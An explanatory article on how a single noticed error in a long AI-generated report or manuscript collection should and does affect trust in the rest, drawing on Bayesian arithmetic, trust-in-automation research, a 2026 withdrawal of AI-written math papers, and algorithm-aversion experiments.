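# How one visible error changes trust in long AI-generated work

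## The problem and the terms it needs

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write research reports, proofs and financial analyses that contain dozens or hundreds of separate claims. Few readers check every claim, so a reader who notices one plain mistake has to decide how much to trust the rest. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety have each studied parts of that decision, usually as research on trust in automation, reliance on advice or the grading of model outputs.

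Suppose an AI-written report makes 100 factual claims. The reader happens to know one of the figures, a company's revenue for last year, and sees that the report has it wrong. The reader has not checked the other 99 claims. The wrong figure is a salient error, meaning a mistake that a reader notices and remembers, whether or not it is the most important one in the report.

The example is close to what recent systems produce. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents, which wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies, with an average of 48 to 63 claims per memo depending on the agent. An automated check compared all 77,272 claims with the companies' official disclosures. The disclosures contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, mostly because a number was wrong. Yet 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted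 claim, and nothing in the text marked which one it was. Human reviewers checked 200 of the contradictions and confirmed 94%. In *DealsFlow* (2026), a paper on a system that screens start-ups for venture capital investors, two reviewers checked 240 cited claims by hand and found 84% fully supported, and 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction.

So the reader with the wrong revenue figure is in an ordinary situation. Roughly four options are open:

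- correct the figure and go on reading, as one would with a typo;
- check more of the claims before deciding anything;
- keep the report but believe every claim in it somewhat less;
- discard the report, which is whole-output rejection.

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues point out that if all the errors in an output are hard to spot, nothing prompts this kind of check. The figures are also self-reported, so they may overstate how often people check.

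### Trust and reliance

Trust is a reader's belief that a system or its output is right, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the reader does with the output, such as using it, checking it, paying for it or discarding it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and stresses that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Trust can also fall while reliance hardly changes. The reader of the 100-claim report might lower their rating of it from nine out of ten to six, then paste the other 99 claims into a presentation because the meeting is in an hour.

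Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a gap of this kind. Students answered two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations for some students, and in none of them for others. In one experiment, nobody told the students which answers were correct, and afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how often the chatbot had been wrong. Students with the always-wrong chatbot gave it 4.0 on average, against 3.0 from students with the always-right one, so they had noticed the errors to some extent. But on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about from the start, the two groups adopted the chatbot's answer at almost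 the same rate (89% and 90%).

Feedback changed the result in a companion experiment, where students learned the correct answer after every conversation. Adoption on the fifth question was 61% for the always-wrong chatbot and 95% for the always-right one. The reader who knows the true revenue figure is arguably closer to this case, because they know an error occurred. However, both experiments compare separate groups of students and measure whether people take a chatbot's next piece of advice, not what they do with the rest of a document they already have.

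*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern among 48 physicians and final-year medical students, who used an AI aid to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The study lowered the aid's accuracy from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten recordings. Average trust ratings fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and participants continued to take too much of the aid's advice. Their accuracy with the aid fell from 81% to 58%. Half of the participants had to give their own judgement before seeing the aid's verdict, and in the later blocks these unaided judgements were more accurate than judgements made with the aid. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the aid had become less reliable, so the study is better evidence that trust ratings and use diverge than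 of how people respond to a mistake they have clearly seen.

The evidence on this is mostly self-reported. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 187 LLM users, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, meaning output that sounds plausible but is false. About half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a significant one. One user had become "a bit suspicious" but did not use ChatGPT any less. A few seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

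### Calibration and discrimination

A fall in trust can be an improvement only if trust was too high before. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the output is right. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They link overtrust to a failure in behaviour they call misuse, and distrust to one they call disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills did the opposite, rejecting automated controllers and losing part of the controllers' benefit.

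More recent work mostly uses the words overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 sets of experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. A reader can do both in the same report, for example by keeping an incorrect profit margin (overreliance) and discarding a correct market-share figure (underreliance). Averaging the reader's reliance over the whole report would hide both errors.

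Suppose that ten of the 100 claims are wrong: the revenue figure and nine others that the reader has not found. (Luo and colleagues found a much lower rate; ten keeps the numbers round.) The reader, now wary, rejects a third of the remaining 99 claims more or less at random. On average, that removes three wrong claims and 30 right ones. Of the 66 claims left, 60 are right, or 91%, the same proportion as among the 99. The reader has lost 30 right claims, and the rest are no more reliable than before.

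A second reader rejects only ten claims, seven of which are wrong, and keeps 89, of which 87 (nearly 98%) are right. This reader doubts less than the first but does better because they have more discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to accept right claims and reject wrong ones, which is different from how much a reader trusts the work overall.

A reader's trust can be well calibrated even if the reader cannot discriminate between correct and incorrect claims. Someone who believes each of the 99 remaining claims with 91% confidence has perfectly calibrated trust but no idea which nine are wrong. Signal detection theory makes the same distinction by separating sensitivity (how well an observer tells a real signal from noise) from response bias (how readily the observer raises the alarm). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory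 to people who supervise AI. If an error only makes a reader quicker to raise the alarm, it has changed the reader's response bias but not their sensitivity.

Trust ratings cannot show which of these has happened. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Measuring how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer, has the same problem, because both measures count compliance whether or not the advice was right. To measure discrimination, a researcher has to know which claims are correct and record what the reader did with each.

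Lee and See add another term that suits long documents, specificity, which is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system. A wrong revenue figure makes the reader doubt the table it came from, or revenue figures generally, if specificity is high, and the whole report if it is low.

### Training on human judgements, and scalable oversight

A reader's verdict on one report can affect others, because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several outputs for the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give preferred outputs higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the predicted chance that people prefer output A to output B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give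 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Christiano and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2017 with agents that played Atari games or controlled robots, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, a set of language models meant to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the human choices as noisy data from which the reward model must infer what people value. Each choice also gives very little information about a report with 100 claims. If a rater prefers report B because report A had the wrong revenue, the record shows only that B was preferred, not which claim decided it or whether A's other 99 claims were better.

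The method also assumes that raters can judge the work. At five minutes a claim, a full check of the 100-claim report takes more than eight hours, and a given rater may be unable to check a long proof however much time they have. Scalable oversight is the common name for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Some split a task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. Others use a second model to look for flaws and point them out to a person, or have two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In all of these designs, the person still sees some errors and misses others, so the method's success depends partly on what they conclude from the errors they see.

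### What an error can damage

People who say that a mistake "destroyed their trust" in a report may mean that they are less likely to believe its other claims, that they are less likely to believe what the system writes next, or that they give the report a lower grade. The grade is the judgement that matters when the reader is a rater and the grade becomes training data.

One of these judgements can change without the others. A reader who traces the wrong revenue figure to a misprint in the source might believe the other 99 claims and order another report from the same system tomorrow, but still rate this one lower because it contains an error. Another reader might decide never to use the system again but still use this report, after an evening of checking, because nothing else is available. Research on trust between people gives some reason to treat such judgements separately. Lee and See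 report that general trust and trust in a specific party do not seem to be reliably related. Employees' trust in a supervisor, for instance, is based on different things from their trust in the organisation.

Researchers have run the most experiments on belief in the system's future work, including those on algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Grades fall more under research on halo and horn effects, in which one good or bad trait affects the ratings of unrelated ones. Belief in the remaining claims of the same work is closest to the reader's problem but has been studied the least.

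The usual design explains much of this imbalance. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's advice and then had the chance to revise. Each case comes with one recommendation, so an error can affect trust only in later cases, not in the rest of the same piece of work. Jones and colleagues used this design with students, and Schlicker and colleagues used it with physicians. Even the evidence about later cases is limited, despite the number of studies. According to Raees and Papangelis, most of the studies score each interaction separately, and how reliance develops over time remains under-explored.

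Applying such results to the 100-claim report assumes that a reader treats claim 37 much as they would treat the next case from the same adviser. An error in the report could reduce trust in the other claims more or less than these experiments suggest. The effect could be larger because the claims come from the same sources and the same run of the model, so an error in one may cast more doubt on the others than it would on a new case next week. It could be smaller because the reader has the whole text and can compare the wrong figure with the claims around it, which the participants could not do with advice they had yet to receive.

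## What one error is evidence of

The wrong revenue figure in the 100-claim report is evidence of how carefully the system worked on everything else. A careless process produces more wrong claims than a careful one, so finding a wrong claim gives a reader some reason to suspect a careless process and to doubt the other 99 claims. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how strong that suspicion should be.

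In words, the reader takes the chance they gave to carelessness beforehand, multiplies it by how likely a careless report was to produce what they found, and divides by how likely they were to find it at all. Write C for "this report is careless" and E for the evidence:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the chance that the report is careless before the check, and P(C | E) is the chance after the check finds E. P(E | C) is the chance of finding E if the report is careless.

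Suppose 90% of reports are careful, with 1% of their claims wrong, and 10% are careless, with 20% wrong. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Before checking any claims, a reader should expect 2.9% of them to be wrong (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%).

The reader now picks one claim at random, checks it and finds it wrong. Out of 1,000 such reports, 900 are careful and 100 are careless. The check would find a wrong claim in nine of the careful reports and 20 of the careless ones. Of those 29 reports, 20 are careless, so the chance that the reader has a careless one is about 69%. The expected error rate among the unchecked claims is then 0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 1%, or about 14%. That is nearly five times what it was before the check, so a sharp loss of trust after a single mistake can be rational.

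### How many claims the reader checked

If the reader instead checked ten random claims and found exactly one wrong, the chance that the report is careless is about 25%, and the expected error rate is 5.7%. A careless report would produce that result 27% of the time (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹), and a careful report 9% of the time (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹).

| Claims checked at random | Found wrong | Chance that the report is careless | Expected error rate |
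|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 14% |
| 5 | 1 | 49% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 25% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1 | under one in 600 million | 1.0% |

The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that the report is careless start at 1 to 9. A claim is 20 times as likely to be wrong in a careless report as in a careful one (20% against 1%), so finding a wrong claim multiplies the odds by 20. A claim is less likely to be correct in a careless report (80% against 99%), so each correct claim multiplies the odds by about 0.81. It takes about 14 correct claims to cancel the effect of one wrong one.

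A reader who checks 20 claims and finds one error should trust the report more than before, because the 19 correct claims outweigh the error. If 100 checks find only that one error, carelessness is almost ruled out. The reader then has nothing left to suspect in that report, but has learned something about the process that produced it, which matters for the next report.

The number of claims checked matters as much as the error, and someone who reports only "I found a mistake" has left that number out.

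What a reader should conclude from one error also depends on what they believed beforehand. A reader who thought only 1% of reports were careless should put the chance that this one is careless at 17% after one random check fails. A reader who thought half were careless should put it at 95%. Both can reason correctly from the same wrong figure and still disagree about the rest of the report.

How much one error changes the expected error rate also depends on the gap between good and bad reports. If careless reports had 3% of their claims wrong instead of 20%, one failed check would raise the expected error rate only from 1.2% to 1.5%. This may be closer to the situation of someone who uses one system, or several of similar quality. The four memo-writing agents that Luo and colleagues tested had between 1.2% and 1.8% of their claims contradicted. If a reader were unsure only about which agent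 wrote a memo, one wrong claim would shift the odds between any two agents by a factor of at most 1.5. But individual memos can differ more than the agents' averages do, and errors can cluster within a memo.

### Errors with a common cause

The calculation so far assumes that errors are independent within each type of report, so once the reader knows that a report is careful, one wrong claim in it doesn't make any other claim more likely to be wrong. This assumption is often false. If the system took the revenue figure from the wrong year's column, it may well have taken the profit and cash-flow figures from that column too.

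Suppose that ten of the 100 claims come from one table. There is a 2% chance that the system copied the whole table from the wrong year, which makes all ten wrong. Otherwise, each figure independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the reader checks one figure and finds it wrong, the chance that the whole table is wrong rises to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%, and the reader should expect about six of the other nine figures to be wrong. The error doesn't change the chance that any of the 90 claims from elsewhere is wrong.

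The best next step is to check a second figure from the same table. If it is right, the reader can drop the wrong-year explanation and treat the first error as an isolated slip. If it is wrong, the chance that the whole table is wrong rises above 99%. Checking a claim from another part of the report would not help distinguish these two explanations. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for attaching trust to a particular part of a system. That is the right response here, provided the reader doubts the right part.

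The memo data suggest that real errors cluster. The memos averaged about 54 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being contradicted, about 56% of the memos would have contained at least one contradiction. Even the lowest error rate combined with the shortest average length gives 44%. Luo and colleagues found contradicted claims in 37% to 41% of memos, fewer than independence would predict. Some of this clustering may come from memos that repeated the same wrong number.

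In the same figures, memos had about 0.8 contradicted claims on average, and those with any had about two. A reader who learns that a memo contains one contradicted claim should therefore expect roughly one more in the rest of it, which is only slightly more than the 0.8 they would expect in a memo they knew nothing about.

Some errors have causes that affect only one claim. If the company's filing had a misprint in the revenue line, a careful system would copy it just as a careless one would. Because the error is equally likely from either system, it doesn't change the odds that the system was careless, and the reader learns nothing about the other claims. Finding out why a claim is wrong can therefore be more useful than finding a second error.

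### Errors that catch the eye

Few readers check claims at random. They check what looks odd, which is far from a random check, or they happen to know one of the figures already. The second case is close to a random check if what the reader knows is unrelated to where the system tends to fail.

Suppose a reader can always spot a wrong claim if a report contains one, and checks only the claim they find most suspicious. That claim will be wrong in every report that contains any error, which means 63% of careful reports (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and practically all careless ones. Finding it wrong therefore raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to just 15%, whereas the same wrong claim, picked at random, raised it to 69%. A reader who hears from a colleague that there is "an error somewhere" in the report learns just as little about carelessness, because most reports of this length contain an error.

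Real readers lie somewhere between these cases, depending on their detection rate, the share of the errors present that they find. Suppose a reader goes through all 100 claims, has a 10% chance of noticing each wrong one, and finds exactly one error. The chance that the report is careless is then 25%, the same as for ten random checks with one failure, because reading 100 claims with a 10% detection rate amounts to about ten full checks. With a detection rate of 1%, the chance of carelessness is 65%, close to the result for a single check. With a rate of 50%, it is about 0.01%, since the reader would have found around ten errors in a careless report.

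Most readers don't know their detection rate, the share of a report's errors that they catch. A single error found in a full read-through could come from an attentive reader of a good report or an inattentive reader of a bad one. Detection rates also differ by type of error, so a reader who is good at catching impossible dates may miss nearly every misread legal ruling. If that reader finds no impossible dates, they still have little evidence about whether the report's legal claims are correct.

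Readers can also be wrong about the error, as Luo and colleagues' automated check sometimes was. Even a low rate of false alarms weakens the evidence, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. If the reader in the first example wrongly rejects just 1% of correct claims, the chance of carelessness after one failed random check drops from 69% to 54%. It makes sense for readers to check their own source before drawing conclusions about the other 99 claims.

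### Estimating the errors nobody has found

A second reviewer can help measure the detection rate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture–recapture, works for errors if two people review the same report separately and compare their lists.

Suppose Ana finds eight errors and Ben finds six, and four are on both lists. Ana caught four of Ben's six, so her detection rate seems to be about two-thirds. If her eight errors are two-thirds of the total, the report has 12. Together the reviewers have found ten different errors (8 + 6 − 4), which leaves about two unfound. In general, if two reviewers find a and b errors, and m errors are on both lists, the estimated total is a × b / m.

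Small overlaps make the estimate very unstable. If Ana and Ben had shared three errors instead of four, the estimated total would have been 16, with five unfound. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero, but the lack of overlap is still informative. Two people who each find one error have more reason to worry about the rest if their errors are different than if they are the same.

The method assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always false, which leads reviewers to underestimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose a report has 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and about eight of them appear on both lists. The method then estimates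 about 15 errors in total, so the reviewers conclude that they have missed only one, when they have missed about 16. Their lists overlap so much because both reviewers caught most of the obvious errors, and the estimate leaves out most of the subtle ones.

Reviewers with different strengths, such as an accountant and a lawyer, are more useful than reviewers with similar ones, such as two accountants. Two copies of the same model would probably make a poor pair because they are likely to miss the same errors. If they find mostly the same errors, that could be due to shared blind spots as easily as to the report having few errors.

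### Chains and lists

One wrong claim is evidence about the process that produced the others. In some works, it also matters because other claims depend on it.

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each relying on the one before, and each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The whole proof then has only a 37% chance of being right. A list of 100 separate facts with the same error rate has, on average, 99 correct entries. One false step breaks the proof even if the other 99 are flawless, whereas a reader can cross out a false entry in the list and keep the rest.

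A false step often invalidates only part of a chain of reasoning. The steps before it still hold, and so does any later step that doesn't use it. The author may also find another way around the gap. A theorem with a broken proof is unproved, but it may still be true.

Most reports contain some claims that depend on one another and some that don't. Suppose that the 100-claim report gives revenue as $120 million when it was $100 million, and profit, correctly, as $12 million. The report's profit margin of 10% is then also wrong (it should be 12%), as are the growth rate and any valuation that uses revenue. If the recommendation to buy the shares depends on that valuation, it is no longer supported. The names of the directors and the date of the latest acquisition don't depend on revenue, so the error doesn't affect them. A reader can trace these dependencies without statistics by asking which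 later claims used the wrong number.

The two kinds of damage need different repairs. Recalculating the margin and the valuation corrects the claims that depended on the wrong figure. After that, the error matters only as evidence of how carefully the system worked, and the reader needs more checks to judge that.

### The 722 manuscripts

A large release of AI-written mathematics illustrates most of these points. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the cause was a sign error (a plus for a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

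The release differs from a single report because its errors are in separate manuscripts, and the case is about how reliable those manuscripts are rather than how much anyone trusted them. But a reader still has to decide what three bad items suggest about the other 719, just as the reader of one report has to decide what an error suggests about the rest of it.

The three withdrawals came from a single sign error, so they are weaker evidence than three independent failures would be. Some of the manuscripts depend on others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, here the question of whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the chance that all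 three were sound would be 86%. The first question about any other manuscript is therefore whether it uses the withdrawn construction.

The error rate also depends on how many papers were checked. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is 0.4%, but this would be the error rate only if someone had examined all 722 closely enough to catch such an error. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That leaves about 397 without code, including the three withdrawn papers. The withdrawals don't show how many of the 397 mathematicians had read thoroughly by then. If they had read 20 and found one independent error, the best simple guess would be a 5% error rate and about 19 more errors among the unread ones.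 If they had read 200 and found one, the guess would be 0.5% and about one more.

A withdrawal is also weaker evidence when it is unsurprising, and in a large enough collection the existence of an error is barely evidence at all. Even if only 1% of the 397 papers had a fatal error, the chance that at least one of them did would be 98%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes the repository's own description as warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (unformalized here means without Lean code). The failure of one paper counts mainly against the belief that almost none would fail.

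How OpenAI selected the papers would be a better starting point for estimating the error rate. Leech and colleagues note that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If the selection let through a wrong but convincing proof for just 0.5% of the roughly 3,600 problems the model did not solve, there would be 18 wrong results, or about 5% of the 372. The 0.5% is illustrative, but the example shows why the quality of the selection can matter more than a single withdrawal.

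OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix. Of the 17 changed manuscripts, three could not be repaired, all because of the same error. Counting all 17 as failures would treat an outdated citation like a broken proof. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for mathematics at the research frontier.

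The withdrawals are very weak evidence of errors in the papers with Lean code. The same process produced both groups of papers, but the proof checker checks every step in the Lean code and would reject a step that a sign error made invalid. That check outweighs any suspicion about the process, much as 100 checked claims did in the table above.

This holds only for what the code proves. Xena gives the example of a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³). Lean will accept it as well-formed but will accept no proof of it. Code may also correctly prove something weaker than the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in the release that have Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem.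 OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In its announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company offered formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more as it obtained them.

For about one in eight of those theorems, then, the Lean code doesn't cover the full result, and a reader who stops worrying on seeing "comes with Lean code" is trusting a proof the code hasn't checked. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. Someone who wants to use the corollary can disregard the sign error elsewhere in the release, but using the full theorem still requires reading the written proof.

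By 12 November, five weeks after the withdrawals, Xena still counted three. If mathematicians had been reading the other papers closely during that time, the unchanged count is evidence in those papers' favor, as the 19 correct claims were in the table. The strength of that evidence depends on how many papers they had read, and how thoroughly.

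## Algorithm aversion after a mistake

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader's trust should fall after one wrong revenue figure, but finding out how much trust actually falls after a mistake takes experiments. Psychologists have run most of these experiments with forecasting models far simpler than an LLM. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported the best known of them in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when both make mistakes, and so end up choosing the worse forecaster.

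### Five experiments with a forecasting model

The 361 participants in Study 1 played the part of an MBA admissions officer in a university laboratory. They read application details of real past students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile within the class. The researchers offered them a statistical model, which they said "thoughtful analysts" had built from the same kind of data.

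In the first stage, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each followed by the true result. A second group made their own 15 forecasts and saw the true results. A third group did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1. The choice applied to all ten students.

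The other four studies varied this design:

- Study 2 (206 people) put everyone in the group that saw both forecasters, and compared three payment rules.
- Study 3a (410 people, online) changed the task to ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one paid one.
- Study 3b (1,036 people) repeated Study 3a with a larger sample.
- Study 4 (354 people) returned to the MBA task, but the human alternative was a participant from Study 1 instead of oneself.

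The model was more accurate in all five studies. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Both still made sizable errors. In the first stage of Study 1, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. In Study 3b, the model missed by about four ranks on average and the participants by about eight. Choosing the human therefore cost money. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38.

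People who saw the model's forecasts also saw its mistakes, and they chose the model less often. The original paper shows the shares only in a chart. *An example data analysis* (Study 1) and *Reproducing the original findings* (Study 3b) are worked examples that rerun the paper's published data and give the counts. The table shows these counts alongside confidence ratings on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

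| Forecasts seen in the first stage | Study 1: chose the model | Study 1: confidence in model / self | Study 3b: chose the model | Study 3b: confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 3.04 / 2.70 | 54% | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own only | 63% | 3.17 / 2.47 | 60% | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's only | 26% | 2.49 / 2.60 | 44% | 3.34 / 2.83 |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 / 2.66 | 42% | 3.36 / 2.90 |

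In Study 1, 64% of people who had not seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 24% of those who had. The drop was smaller in the airline task, from 57% to 43%, perhaps because the model's lead was much larger there. Seeing their own forecasts scored made almost no difference to what people chose.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. In the four studies with a comparison group, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although the difference in Study 3a could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

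### Is the reaction to human mistakes really different?

In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model perform, seeing it lowered their confidence in the model, whereas seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human made larger mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people learn more from an algorithm's mistakes than from a person's.

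The exception was Study 4, in which the human forecaster was another participant. In the other three studies, participants were judging themselves, so part of the asymmetry may be that people forgive their own mistakes. But some of it remained in Study 4. Confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 points among people who had seen its forecasts, while confidence in the other participant fell by about 0.2 among people who had seen that participant's forecasts.

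The asymmetry is also weaker when the question is more concrete. In Study 3b, the researchers asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would themselves. People who had seen neither set of forecasts expected 30 from the model and 17 from themselves. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15 from it, and those who had seen only their own expected eight from themselves. Both estimates were about half as high among people who had seen the forecasts, so people did learn from their own mistakes in this sense, but their general confidence in themselves hardly changed.

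Participants answered all these questions after choosing between the model and a human. Those who had just bet on themselves had a reason to rate the model lower, so the ratings cannot show that lost confidence caused the choice.

Participants rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but rated people as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this would expect the model to repeat an error that a person might correct. That might explain why participants reacted more harshly to the model, but the questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether these beliefs affected which forecaster participants chose.

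### Better beliefs and worse choices

The people who abandoned the model judged its accuracy better, on average. In Study 1, the control group thought 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts said 28%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model would have earned $1.78 over ten forecasts at $1 per hit. In Study 3b, the model ranked six of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen its forecasts estimated 15, and the control group estimated 30.

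Trust became better calibrated, but reliance became worse. This can happen because the right choice between forecasters depends on which is better, and both were worse than people expected. Suppose a reader believes that 99% of the claims in the 100-claim report are right, then finds the wrong revenue figure and lowers this estimate to 95%, which happens to be correct. If the reader then discards the report and works from memory, which is right 80% of the time, they end up with less accurate information even though they judged the report more accurately.

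People also seem to favor the human when they are equally confident in the human and the model. After seeing the model's forecasts, participants were about equally confident in the two, and most of those with equal confidence bet on the human. People can also turn away from a model without trusting it less. In Study 2, participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target, chose the model less often than the others did. They were about as confident in the model as the other groups were (2.84 against 2.73), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67).

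### The distance from a long report

Participants in these studies saw 10 or 15 scored forecasts, nearly all wrong by some amount, while the reader of the 100-claim report has seen one claim fail and knows nothing about the other 99. The participants chose badly even though they had a track record, which is better evidence than one error. We can't tell from their choices how a reader responds to a single mistake in a text that otherwise looks fine. No group in the five studies saw a model make exactly one mistake or none at all, so the design cannot separate the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of learning how accurate the model is overall.

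The choice was also different. Participants picked one of two forecasters for all future cases, and the alternative to the model cost them nothing, because they had to make their own forecasts anyway. Somebody who discards a report has to write another one or do without. They can also do something the participants couldn't, which is to keep the parts that survive a check. (In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts.)

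Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a University of Wisconsin experiment that comes closer to testing a single mistake. In it, 160 undergraduates made 14 forecasts about scheduling hospital rooms, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a human specialist. The students reported equal trust in the two advisers at the start. Halfway through, the adviser gave them faulty advice. Many of those with the computer then ignored its advice, while those with the human were more forgiving. The students had seven rounds without an error before the faulty advice, much as a reader may have read 40 sound pages before reaching a wrong figure. However, they rejected advice on later forecasts, and nobody asked them to reconsider the seven pieces of advice they had already taken, which would be a closer parallel to reconsidering the rest of a report.

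### Trust before the first mistake

People who have not seen an algorithm make a mistake often prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them the advice "163 pounds" and let them guess again. Half the participants were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards the people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the people's. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected the opposite.

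Another of their experiments reused the airline task from 2015 without showing participants how either forecaster had performed. Among the 403 participants, 88% of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. The gap suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a preference for one's own opinion.

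Logg and colleagues say that these results are consistent with the 2015 paper. They measured how much people rely on an algorithm before seeing it perform, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how reliance changes afterwards. In the 2015 control groups, more than half chose the model. The findings seem to conflict partly because later papers have cited the 2015 studies as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues also mention work from the 1990s in which people preferred a computer's arguments to a human's and still did after seeing the computer err, so reliance does not always fall after a mistake.

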